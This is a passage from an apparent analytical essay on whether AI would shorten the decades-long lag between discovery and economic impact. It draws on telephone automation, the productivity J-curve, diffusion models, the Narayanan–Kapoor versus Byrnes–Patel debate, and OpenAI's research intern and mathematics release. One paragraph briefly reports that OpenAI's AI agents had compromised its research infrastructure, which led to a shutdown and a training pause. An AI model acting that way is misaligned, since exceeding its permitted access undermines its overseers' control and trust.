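Even then, automatic switching was profitable only in larger markets. Connecting calls by hand gets more complicated as a network grows, because 1,000 customers form about 500,000 possible pairs of callers, and 10,000 form about 50 million. In a small town, a few operators could manage. AT&T therefore automated more of its network as the equipment improved or as towns grew. Feigenbaum and Gross's *Answering the Call of Automation* reports that AT&T replaced operators in more than half of the national network between 1920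 and 1940.

So the reorganisation was easier than the century-long delay suggests, because for much of that time it made sense to leave the small exchanges alone. AI that made switches cheaper would have shortened this part of the delay. It could also have traced what depended on the operators and planned the new numbering system. It would have had less effect on how quickly millions of customers changed their telephones and habits.

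### The productivity J-curve

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Paul David responded in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that computers might be at the stage electric motors had reached around 1900, when firms owned them but had not yet reorganised around them. American productivity growth did roughly double between 1995 and 2004, but then fell back.

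Part of the puzzle may be a measurement problem. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) point out in *The Productivity J-Curve* that firms spend heavily on new processes, business models and skills when they adopt a technology like computing. This spending creates something valuable, but national accounts record little of it as investment.

Imagine a firm with 100 workers who each make one unit a year. The firm moves 20 of them from production to redesigning how it works for a year, so output falls to 80 units. Measured productivity falls by 20%, because official figures include the 20 workers' wages but not the new process they created. The next year, all 100 workers are back in production and make 130 units. Measured productivity rises by more than 60%, although the new process is only 30% more productive than the old one. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs past its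 starting point, roughly in the shape of a J.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that counting the hidden investment connected with computer hardware and software would raise the level of US productivity at the end of 2017 by 15.9%. Accountants don't record these assets, so the researchers infer their value, largely from what investors pay for firms that own a lot of computing equipment. If investors were too optimistic, the estimate is too high. In a 2018 draft, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson found that AI's effect on the productivity figures was small but growing.

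The J-curve helps explain why a technology may seem useless for years, but a dip in productivity does not prove that a rise will follow. David warns that firms also spend money on "blind alleys" that they later abandon, and in the early years these look the same in the statistics as a successful reorganisation.

If AI did the redesign, the imaginary firm could leave its 20 workers in production. Its output would dip much less, and its managers would need less courage to begin. The firm would still lose some output while it moved machines and corrected early mistakes.

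### Faster tasks and finished products in 2026

Recent evidence on AI looks rather like the first phase of electrification. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang compared how much code people wrote with how much software they released. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026), AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

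The stage formula shows how this could happen. If AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast and nothing else changes, releases rise by 30% when coding takes up about 36% of the work behind each release. The rest might be deciding what to build, reviewing the code and testing it. This interpretation is rough because more coding activity is not the same as faster coding, and some of the extra code may have been trivial.

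McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 40% of surveyed companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. But the share of respondents who reported any effect on their company's operating profit stayed at 37%. Executives' answers are a crude measure, and the question did not cover the size of the effect. Real gains can also fail to show up in profit, since competition may force firms to pass their savings on to customers.

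Both results are good evidence against assuming that a worker who does one task three times as fast will produce three times as much. But they come from people using AI within organisations designed for people, so they don't show what would happen if AI also reviewed, tested and released the code and answered users' questions, which are the steps that may now be holding releases back. The weak response of downloads would be harder to fix through full automation, because producing more software doesn't increase people's limited need for it or the limited time they have to find it.

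David describes a similar problem with personal computers. In the 1980s firms gave them to individual employees, who produced more documents and better-looking ones. This was easier than reorganising a whole department, but it did little for the group's productivity. Giving each employee an AI assistant could have the same result, which is a reason to look at what AI could do when it redesigns the department.

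### If AI did the reorganising

Arena Magazine's *The Diffusion Dilemma* (2025) argues that even artificial general intelligence would need complementary innovations, and that people would have to rebuild financial, legal and organisational systems to work with it. The first claim is convincing, because a firm that installs excellent software but keeps its old procedures is still badly organised. But under full-chain automation, AI rather than people would do much of the rebuilding.

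Software and planning would speed up most. Replacing a company's old computer system can take years, partly because nobody fully understands what the old one does. Sumner's rewrite of half a million lines of code in 11 days suggests how fast this could become where good tests exist. Most companies have no such tests, so AI would have to write them first, by studying old records and watching how employees work. It could then run the new system alongside the old one and compare the results before anyone relied on the new one. Some of this comparison takes a fixed amount of time. An accounting system, for instance, has to get through the end of a financial year, although engineers can replay past years to find many of the faults sooner.

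Training would change even more. A firm that teaches 10,000 employees a new procedure has to take each of them away from work. If AI does their work instead, developers can update one system and copy it to every site the same day. Where people still do the work, AI could tutor each of them, but they would still need practice.

Free expertise may not be enough to make firms replace equipment they already own. In 1905 Detroit Edison offered to lend motors to manufacturers and to design and install their systems at no charge. This spared manufacturers much of the skilled work that AI is supposed to automate. Yet Devine says that utilities had less success with firms that already generated their own power than with firms building new plants. Manufacturers were unwilling to abandon equipment they had paid for, even when the engineering was free. AI could go further by making the replacement equipment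 much cheaper, but only if the manufacturing stage had already sped up.

Employees and managers may also resist a reorganisation that eliminates their jobs, and with reason. Feigenbaum and Gross found that ten years after a city switched to mechanical exchanges, its former telephone operators were more likely to be in lower-paid work or out of work. Young women who entered the labour market later were no less likely to be employed overall, because the number of other jobs had grown. Most of the benefits went to people who had no say in the decision. AI could design a compensation scheme in minutes, but the firm's owners would have to agree to pay for it.

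### Starting a new firm instead

A new firm can avoid the reorganisation because it has no old equipment, procedures or staff. In 1892, more than 25 years before AT&T began automating, a small company in La Porte, Indiana, opened the first commercial automatic telephone exchange. It had no large operator-based system to replace. AI could make such firms far easier to start, because it could write the software, handle the accounts and do most of the work from the first day.

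But a new firm has to find customers. If it began with 1% of a market and doubled its share every year, it would take between five and six years to reach 50%, and very few firms grow that fast for so long. Many AI-run firms could enter at once, which would help, but they would compete for the same cautious buyers.

Other obstacles depend on the industry:

- **Licences:** A new bank or hospital needs official permission, and the authority may want to see experienced people in charge.
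- **Data:** An established insurer has decades of claims to learn from. A new one has none, and its rival has no reason to share.
- **Access to networks:** For years AT&T refused to connect most independent telephone companies to its long-distance network. The independents built regional lines of their own, but they had no national network to match AT&T's.
- **Capital:** A software firm can rent computers by the hour, but a steel maker has to build a mill before it sells anything.

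Established firms also have an advantage because they have already paid for their equipment. A steel company can keep an existing mill open as long as the price of steel covers the mill's running costs, while a new company must also cover the cost of building a mill. In a market that isn't growing, the new company can drive out the old mill only if its total cost is lower than the old mill's running cost. An owner applies the same test when deciding whether to scrap a machine early.

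This protects established firms much less where wages are the main expense. A translation agency or a law firm owns little equipment, and its running costs are mostly salaries. If AI did the same work for a tenth of the price, a new firm could cover all its costs and still charge far less than its rivals pay their staff. Complementary investment could take months instead of years in parts of the service sector, wherever licences and customers allow it. In steel, electricity and railways, most of the change would wait until old equipment wore out, demand grew, or new equipment became cheap enough to justify scrapping the old.

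## Diffusion: adopting a tool or hiring a worker

After a few firms have rebuilt their work around a technology, most others still take years to follow. This last stage takes eight years in the illustrative 40-year timeline. AI could shorten it by helping people choose, install and learn new products. But AI must itself spread, and researchers disagree about whether adopting it is more like buying a machine or hiring a worker.

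### How fast an S-shaped curve rises

The logistic curve, introduced earlier, rests on a simple assumption about how people learn from one another. If x is the share of potential users who have adopted a technology, then:

dx/dt = bx(1 − x)

Adoption is slow at first because non-users have few users to learn from, and slow at the end because few non-users are left. The constant b sets the speed. Solving the equation gives:

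ln(x / (1 − x)) = bt + constant

As adoption rises from 10% to 90%, the ratio of users to non-users grows 81-fold, from 1/9 to 9. The natural logarithm of 81 is about 4.4, so the rise takes about 4.4/b years.

| b | Yearly growth in users at the very start | Years from 1% to 10% | Years from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.35 times | 8.0 | 14.6 |
| 0.55 | 1.7 times | 4.4 | 8.0 |
| 1.2 | 3.3 times | 2.0 | 3.7 |
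| 2.2 | 9 times | 1.1 | 2.0 |

In the illustrative timeline, full automation cut diffusion from eight years to two. If those years cover the rise from 10% to 90% adoption, the growth rate b has to increase from 0.55 to 2.2, and the number of users has to grow ninefold in the first year. A free app can grow that fast, but a product that somebody has to deliver and install rarely does.

The equation assumes that people wait to see how a product works for others. If AI advisers could judge it reliably on the day it went on sale, nobody would need to wait. A constant fraction of the remaining non-users might then adopt each year:

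dx/dt = a(1 − x)

With b = 0.6, the logistic curve takes about eleven years to go from 1% to 90%. With a = 0.6, the second curve takes less than four years. Good advice could therefore save a lot of time where people hold back because they lack information, but it would save little where they lack money or dislike the product.

### What an adopter has to do

Suppose AI discovers a new blood test that a hospital could use. The hospital has to find out about the test, judge whether it is worth having, decide to buy it, install it and learn to use it.

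| Step | What AI could do for the hospital | What could still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Read every announcement and pick out the relevant ones | Almost nothing |
| Judging | Compare the evidence and check it against past patients' records | A trial on new patients, if the records do not settle the matter |
| Deciding | Prepare the budget, the contract and the case for buying | Getting managers and doctors to agree |
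| Installing | Write the software and plan the changes | Delivery, building work and access to other systems |
| Learning | Tutor the staff or do some of the work itself | Practice, and changing doctors' habits |

As an invented example, suppose the five steps took 6, 12, 9, 12 and 9 months, so that adoption took four years. AI might cut noticing to almost nothing, judging to three months, installing to four and learning to three. If people still took nine months to decide, the total would be 19 months, nearly half of it spent on the decision. If AI also made the decision, almost instantly, the total would fall to 10 months. The speed of adoption would therefore depend heavily on whether people delegate the decision, and an AI may be able to choose a blood test long before any hospital lets it sign the contract.

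### Access, frequency and depth

People often disagree about how fast AI itself is spreading because they measure different things. Some count how many people have access to AI or have tried it. Others measure how often people use it, or how much of a job they hand over to it.

OpenAI reported 400 million weekly ChatGPT users in February 2025 and 800 million that October. These figures count someone who asks for one recipe a week the same as a programmer who uses ChatGPT all day. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts very rapid AI progress, discusses an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI. Most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. Personal computers had reached only 20% of people after three years, but buying a computer is a much bigger commitment than opening a free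 website.

Firms have adopted AI more slowly. In the US Census Bureau's survey, the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in the eight months to the summer of 2026. If every firm eventually adopts AI, b is about 0.38, and adoption would take about twelve years to rise from 10% to 90%. The survey figures are rounded, so anything from nine to sixteen years would fit. Deep use would take longer to spread, because the survey counts a firm as a user even if it uses AI for only one minor task.

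Deep use has spread much faster inside AI companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. If the starting share was 3%, b was nearly 4, about ten times the figure for American firms. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code. In April 2025 he said well over 30% of new code involved AI suggestions that engineers had accepted.

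Both companies sell AI and report their own figures, so they have reason to choose flattering measures. They also count in different ways. Anthropic's engineers are close to ideal adopters, because they know the technology well and work for the firm that makes it. AI can also write most of the code without doing most of the work, as the small rise in software releases mentioned earlier suggests.

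Revenue measures how much customers pay. OpenAI's revenue was running at more than $20 billion a year by the end of 2025. Axios reported in September 2026, citing unnamed sources, that the figure was near $70 billion. Reuters, citing one source, put Anthropic's above $65 billion at the end of July. These figures are uncertain, and they project a recent rate of sales over a full year.

### AI as a normal technology

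In April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, the best-known essay arguing for slow diffusion. They compare AI to electricity and object to utopian and dystopian forecasts that treat it as something like "a separate species" (quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *AI Normal Technology*, 2025).

The essay *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes the invention of AI methods, the development of products that use them (which it calls innovation) and the diffusion of those products. In a slide presentation of the same name, Narayanan further divides diffusion into early adoption and adaptation. For example, researchers invent language models, a company builds a code editor around one, and individuals start making simple apps with the editor. Much later, software may adapt so much that everyone has their own version.

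Different factors limit the speed of each stage. The program AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours because it could play against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers had to make them safer before letting them drive in harder conditions and collect more data. Diffusion depends on how fast people and institutions change. Better AI methods remove only the limit on the first stage, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's impact to be slow even if methods improve arbitrarily fast.

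Their evidence includes about 50 uses of software to predict what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most of these tools still rely on statistical techniques that are decades old. Another example is a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it. These examples show that institutions are cautious when mistakes can do serious harm. They are weaker evidence that institutions would be slow to adopt a tool that worked, since hospitals were right to distrust the sepsis tool.

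Narayanan and Kapoor answered their critics in September 2025 in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology. They said that many of the limits on AI are outside the AI system, so it cannot overcome them by improving its own design. They also said that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's sympathy for their view. They distinguished the time individuals take to learn, which is fairly predictable, from changes that many organisations have to make together. American air traffic control, for example, still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks are obvious.

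Air traffic control is a strong example of how the delay could persist, because AI could design a new system and still not persuade everyone involved to adopt it. But many purchases need only one firm to agree. For these, AI as Normal Technology's *AGI is not a milestone* argues that AI agents will not be "drop-in replacements" for workers, since firms will have to test them and fit them into their procedures. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of what people can.

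Narayanan and Kapoor also call their view a prescription as well as a prediction. They want people to keep AI as a tool under human oversight, and think businesses have good reasons to do so. If they are right, adoption will continue at something like human speed. But this part of the forecast depends on what firms choose, and those that let AI do the testing and fitting could move faster.

### Cowen's slow institutions

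The economist Tyler Cowen also expects slow change, but puts more emphasis on the kinds of organisations that make up the economy. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025), a post on his blog Marginal Revolution, he points out that government, education and health care adopt new methods slowly and already account for much of spending. Like Clancy, he expects the slow sectors' share to grow as AI makes other things cheaper.

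Cowen also thinks human steps such as drug approval will matter more as AI improves. He expects AI to add about half a percentage point to annual growth. After 40 years, this would make the economy about 22% larger than it would be without AI.

His argument applies well to public services, whose users often can't go elsewhere. A university can survive for decades with old methods because students want its degrees and governments help pay for them. The argument applies less well to batteries, which car makers can buy from a new supplier. AI might therefore bring better batteries into wide use long before it changes how universities teach.

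### Byrnes's skilled immigrants

The AI researcher Steven Byrnes thinks economists like Cowen have the wrong kind of AI in mind. *Four ways econ makes people dumber re future AI* defines AGI as a system that can do what ambitious adults do, such as founding companies, learning new skills and operating unfamiliar robots after very little practice. When people say that new technologies take a long time to integrate, Byrnes answers that skilled, enterprising immigrants join an economy immediately and that AGI will be able to do whatever they do. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) quotes this answer in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*.

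Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* contrasts three views of what happens when a firm wants AI for a new kind of work, such as industrial design. People who see AI as normal technology expect human engineers to adapt it to the task. Many AI researchers expect other AI systems to do the adapting. Byrnes thinks nobody will need to adapt it, because he expects AGI to learn the work itself, just as a person can learn industrial design without anyone redesigning the human brain. But he doubts that language models will ever be able to learn this way and expects a different kind of AI to do so. His argument therefore provides little evidence about how fast firms should be adopting today's products.

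The analogy is partly right. *Earnings Gap Dynamics Between Highly Educated Immigrants and US-Born counterparts* reports that immigrants in American computing jobs earn 5% more than comparable US-born workers after one year, but visa rules and employers select these immigrants carefully. IZA World of Labor's *Skill-based immigration, economic integration, and economic performance* finds that skilled immigrants have better job prospects than other immigrants but still face serious difficulties. Finding paid work is also easier than reaching a position of authority. Experienced foreign doctors already have the skill to practise in the United States, but the rules for proving it have usually delayed them by requiring them to repeat years of supervised training.

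AI would have some advantages over an immigrant in gaining trust. Patel points out that hiring is risky because employers cannot easily tell good applicants from bad ones. Once a firm has checked one AI system, it can run a thousand copies without checking each one. But if that system has a hidden flaw, every copy has it, and anyone who learns how to fool one can fool the others. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that the cost of automating work is falling faster than the cost of checking it, so human checking will become the limit on growth. Firms check experienced employees less than new ones, and they could also check AI less once it had a long record of good work. Building that record would take time, though a thousand copies could do it faster than one person.

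Liability is harder to transfer. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website's chatbot gave him wrong information about a discount. The airline had argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Employers also pay for many of their employees' mistakes, but employees have a reason to be careful because they can lose their jobs or professional licences. In late 2025 several insurers asked American regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from business policies. If AI's errors become rare and predictable, insurers will probably want to sell cover for them, so this obstacle may last years but seems unlikely to last decades.

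An AI worker also needs private information. Patel imagines one that reads all of a company's messages and documents in minutes, much faster than a new employee could. The company would have to give it permission first, and a hospital or bank may not send its files to an outside supplier. Many firms already store their files on Microsoft's or Amazon's computers, so they already accept a similar risk. Some of what a new employee learns is not written down, such as which customer always pays late but never defaults.

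People may also refuse to work with AI however good it is. Dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts have a contract until 2030 that bars fully automated port terminals. Some patients will insist on a human doctor. Immigrants also face hostility and discrimination, but they can move to an employer who welcomes them, and so could AI. Refusal is a bigger obstacle where one group controls access to something everyone needs, as dockworkers do with ports.

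The analogy is therefore strongest for work that a person can do remotely, that needs no licence and that the client can check. Much of software, design and bookkeeping fits this description. But the analogy applies to the spread of AI workers, not to the spread of what they invent. Even if every battery company hired AI workers overnight, drivers would still decide when to replace their cars, and the average car in the United States is nearly 13 years old.

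### Patel on missing capability

Patel, who expects AGI within ten or twenty years, also infers from the immigrant argument that firms would already be using AI everywhere if it were as capable as a skilled worker. He calls the claim that technology simply takes a long time to spread "cope", because he thinks it hides the models' shortcomings.

Patel gives the example of a biologist who has to decide whether dots on her slides are macrophages, a type of immune cell, or only look like them. An AI researcher told her that image classification was a standard problem and that his field could easily train a model for it. Patel thinks this overlooks that every laboratory prepares its slides differently and that nobody will pay to train a separate model for each small task. A human assistant learns the task from a few corrections and moves on to the next one.

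The example shows that part of the disagreement is about how to classify the same work. Narayanan and Kapoor would treat fitting AI to each laboratory as part of innovation and diffusion, whereas Patel treats the need for fitting as a fault in the AI. If Patel is right about this, AI that learned on the job would remove a barrier that looks like slow diffusion today, but not barriers such as professional licences or union contracts.

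Patel also argues from revenue, saying that knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year and AI companies about four orders of magnitude less. Even in December 2025, the gap was closer to three orders of magnitude, since ten thousand times OpenAI's $20 billion would be $200 trillion, more than the whole world produces in a year. If the reports for 2026 are right, OpenAI and Anthropic now have a combined revenue of about $135 billion a year. If knowledge workers earn, say, $30 trillion, that is still less than 0.5% of their wages, so AI is not yet doing most knowledge work.

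But low revenue doesn't show why AI is doing so little of the work. Revenue would also be low if AI could do it but firms were slow to adopt AI. Revenue could even be low while AI did a great deal of work, if competition forced AI companies to charge a hundredth of what a person costs.

### Whether the boldest adopters set the pace

The AI Futures Project thinks Narayanan and Kapoor pay too much attention to the most cautious institutions. A hospital may spend years choosing a sepsis tool while its doctors ask ChatGPT about their patients without telling anyone. The group cites one study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

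The figure for doctors is probably too high for the profession as a whole. In a larger survey by the American Medical Association, 66% of doctors used AI for any purpose in 2024, many of them for paperwork. Still, individual use clearly spread faster than official purchases. A general chatbot needs little installation, and a doctor can try it on one question without committee approval.

AI Futures Project expects three groups to matter most: AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies can use their own models immediately, as Anthropic's code figures suggest. In the group's forecast, this leads to far more capable AI, which helps persuade officials to remove other obstacles. The group says some government archives still resist computers, but this doesn't stop the rest of the world from changing.

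This argument is good when a few adopters alone can produce the effect. One laboratory with excellent AI could discover a drug, and one army could change the balance of power. But a cure improves public health only when ordinary hospitals use it. The group accepts that factories will face more barriers, because they need robots and new equipment.

Bold firms can also determine the pace of adoption by taking customers from cautious ones. The logistic equation describes this process too, if x is the bold firms' share of the market and b is the difference between the two groups' growth rates. If bold firms grow by 35% a year while the others don't grow, b is 0.3, and the bold firms take nearly 15 years to go from 10% to 90% of the market. To do it in 3.7 years, they would have to more than triple in size every year relative to their rivals, which is conceivable for a cheap online service but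 not for a chain of hospitals.

### What would separate the two explanations

Limited use of AI in 2026 fits both explanations. Firms may not yet have reorganised to benefit from capable AI, as the productivity J-curve would suggest, or AI may not yet be good enough to justify reorganising. The rapid growth in AI revenue doesn't show which explanation is right, because models improved while customers were learning to use them. The use of AI in coding doesn't either, because AI is especially good at coding, but programmers can also test its work quickly and need no licence to use it.

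A slow start is also poor evidence about what comes later. *AI is not normal technology* accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but denies that this makes it a normal technology. The value of b can change. Census figures describe how firms respond to today's AI, and Byrnes expects them to respond very differently to AI that they don't have to fit into their operations.

Tracking firms' use of an unchanged AI model could show whether slow adaptation or missing capability was holding them back. Firms can download an open-weight model and run it unchanged for years. If they kept giving it more of their work, slow adaptation must have been the obstacle. If its use levelled off within months and total AI use rose only when better models appeared, missing capability would be the better explanation. The software around the model would also have to stay much the same, because improvements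 to it could account for the extra use.

Once AI is more capable, the market for remote contractors could test whether it spreads like a tool or like a hired worker. A firm can hire a bookkeeper or programmer in another country within weeks and may never meet them. Suppose AI matched such contractors in blind trials lasting several months, including at awkward tasks such as asking colleagues for missing information. If Byrnes and Patel are right, AI should then take over most of these contracts within a year or two, which would mean a b of at least 2. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect a much slower change. If firms still preferred human contractors at the same price after ten years, skill could not explain it, and the likely reasons would be trust, liability or human refusal.

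The two sides might not agree on when AI had passed such a trial. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that any test can reproduce how messy real work is, and say that firms will learn what AI can do only by deploying it. They are nevertheless developing the Holistic Agent Leaderboard to detect when AI agents become capable enough to have large effects in particular fields. *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a discussion published in Asterisk, includes a proposal to judge whole worldviews against a set of indicators agreed in advance, because no single forecasting question captures the dispute. One useful indicator would be how quickly AI replaces remote contractors, since this avoids much of the delay caused by factories, licences and old equipment.

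## Which milestone the objection defeats

How fast firms would adopt AI matters to the lag objection only once AI can do the work. Forecasters who expect AI to "automate science" have very different amounts of work in mind, so the objection is much stronger against some versions of the milestone than others. Proving a theorem, for example, takes only a computer, while developing a drug also takes laboratories, volunteers and a factory.

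### Three versions of the milestone

- Digital research: AI can do all the research that a person could do at a computer, such as mathematics, programming and data analysis.
- Full R&D: AI can do all research and development, including laboratory experiments, prototypes and pilot plants.
- Nearly all work: AI can also build and run factories, prepare applications to regulators, reorganise firms and help customers adopt new products.

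The objection's first two premises are that discoveries have usually taken decades to have an effect, and that most of the delay came after the discovery. Both are about the past, so they hold whichever milestone a forecaster chooses. Whether the third premise holds, that AI leaves the causes of the later delay in place, depends heavily on the milestone.

| Milestone | What AI leaves in place | Lag in the 40-year example |
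|---|---|---|
| Digital research | Laboratory work and nearly every later cause of delay | About 38 years |
| Full R&D | Building plants, approval, reorganisation and adoption | 27.5 years |
| Nearly all work | Fixed time, human consent, and the time it takes to build new machines and retire old ones | 12.5 years |

The first row assumes that half of the five years of invention is computer work, which AI does ten times faster. The other rows use the speed-up factors from the earlier example.

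The objection that the delay between discovery and economic impact will last decades holds for most physical products if AI automates only digital research. If AI automates nearly all work, the objection supports only the weaker claim that there will be some delay.

The full R&D milestone is harder to judge. A robot that can run a pilot plant could probably do much of the work in a factory, and an AI that can manage a research programme could probably manage a reorganisation. Anyone who expects AI to do all R&D while people still do nearly everything else has to explain why AI would not take over the other work too. The 27.5 years in the table is therefore probably too long, unless customers or the law keep AI out of the later stages.

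### OpenAI's research intern

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company relied on its own measurements and calls them preliminary.

By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were getting 3.1 eight-hour days of work from AI agents for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at public prices. Experiments per researcher were at their highest since OpenAI began tracking them in January 2025, but the company had acquired much more computing power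 over that period.

Someone still had to intervene at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The agents did very little high-level planning, and people still decided which ideas to pursue. So the intern falls well short of the digital research milestone, even in the field that OpenAI knows best. The company hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

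OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time, and computing power may become a tighter limit. Safety concerns have already slowed its research. In July, after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It also paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. The need for human consent can therefore delay even research done entirely on computers.

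### The October mathematics release

Mathematics is a better test of digital research because it needs no laboratory and AI has made more progress in it. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most expensive service for individuals.

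International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists claimed proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems, and of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture connected with the distribution of prime numbers. None of the results solves any of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. But they advance many fields, according to The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026).

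OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts a day after releasing them because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction in the other two, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI also revised 14 more. A company representative said that about half of the results had been released without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. These corrections are a good reason not to count all 372 groups as discoveries yet, though they don't show that most of the results are wrong.

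OpenAI also published many of the proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. This should remove much of the work of checking, but someone still has to confirm that the code matches the paper. In September OpenAI had released a claimed solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem about fluid flow. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that its Lean code did not match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code probably contains a correct solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

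When AI speeds up one stage and people still do the next, a queue forms between them. Researchers said, for example, that checking the October release could take years, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research*. At two weeks per manuscript, one expert would need about 30 years to check all 722. Thirty experts could finish in a year, but only a few people may understand any one problem.

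People also have to understand a result before they can build on it. One mathematician wrote in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that a senior colleague had found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) reports that an advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI had consulted called the release the start of a process, since people need time to fit the results into what they already know. If AI also did the follow-up research, it might not have to wait for people to understand the proofs. But engineers would still want good reasons to trust a bridge or a medical device that depended on one of those proofs.

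So far the uses have been within mathematics. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that an AI-generated result the company shared in May, which disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points, has already inspired further work. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) suggests that AI's mathematical ability could speed up discoveries in medicine and engineering. News coverage in October reported no practical use of the new results, but this only weakly supports the objection because a few weeks is too short to expect one.

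### From a proof to a faster program

A result announced on 26 October shows how even computer science can have a lag. OpenAI claimed to have disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that the time any algorithm needs to solve the hardest puzzles of a certain logical type grows exponentially with the number of variables. The claimed disproof describes an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than that, according to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*. Outside experts, including two of the computer scientists who proposed the hypothesis, are due to check it.

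If the proof is right, it matters a great deal to theory, but the new algorithm may be useless in practice. Suppose an old algorithm takes 1.3ⁿ steps for n variables and a new one takes 2^(10√n). The new one is faster only above about 700 variables, where both need more than 10⁷⁹ steps, which is more than any computer could finish. Researchers would have to find a much better version before anyone could use it.

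The objection is weak even against the digital research milestone when both the discovery and its use are digital, because some such discoveries would have effects quickly. A company could put a better scheduling or data-compression algorithm into a software update within weeks, without involving a factory or, perhaps, a regulator. A way to break widely used encryption could do harm even sooner, because attackers would not need anyone's consent.

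### Why ordinary jobs might come first

The lag objection assumes that AI automates research while people still handle engineering and adoption. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett challenge this order in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (Epoch AI, March 2025). They argue that fully automating R&D requires such a wide range of abilities that AI would be able to do most other jobs first.

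Their main example is the job of a medical scientist. They took 14 tasks from O*NET, an American database of what people do in each occupation, and judged whether each could be done with abstract reasoning alone, meaning work that needs only language, logic or mathematics, such as writing reports or coding. Only six tasks qualified, including one of the five most important. The tasks that did not qualify included preparing tissue samples, operating microscopes and handling toxic materials safely. They then had GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, classify tasks in 12 research occupations, and found that much of the work required either physical presence or complex use of a computer.

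Some of these judgements are debatable, such as Erdil and Barnett's claim that abstract reasoning is enough to teach laboratory procedures but not to plan and direct studies. Their count of tasks also doesn't show how much time each one takes. And AI has become better at long computer tasks since they wrote, as the agents in Kirgis's study showed. Their case is stronger for physical tasks, because an AI that can prepare tissue samples and repair laboratory equipment could probably do many manual jobs too.

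Erdil and Barnett also argue that R&D contributes less to growth than people assume. American labour productivity grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. They attribute 0.2 percentage points of this to private R&D and estimate that public R&D added about as much, so the two account for roughly a fifth. About half the growth came from giving workers more equipment and buildings. The rest came from sources such as better management and learning on the job.

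They think automating labour in general would therefore be worth more than automating research. They put the labour elasticity of output at about 0.6, meaning 10% more labour would raise output by roughly 6%. Their figure for R&D is about a fifth of that, so 10% more R&D would raise output by little more than 1%. The United States also spends about 20 times as much on all labour as on R&D labour. Still, they accept that AI used only for R&D would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth.

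The estimate of one-fifth is probably too low, since firms buy some new equipment only because research has improved it. The standard growth model allows for this by dividing technology's contribution by labour's share of income. With a share of 0.6, R&D's 0.4 percentage points become about 0.67, or 35% of productivity growth. This is still a minority, so the conclusion holds. But growth figures also miss much of the benefit of a new medicine to the people whose lives it saves.

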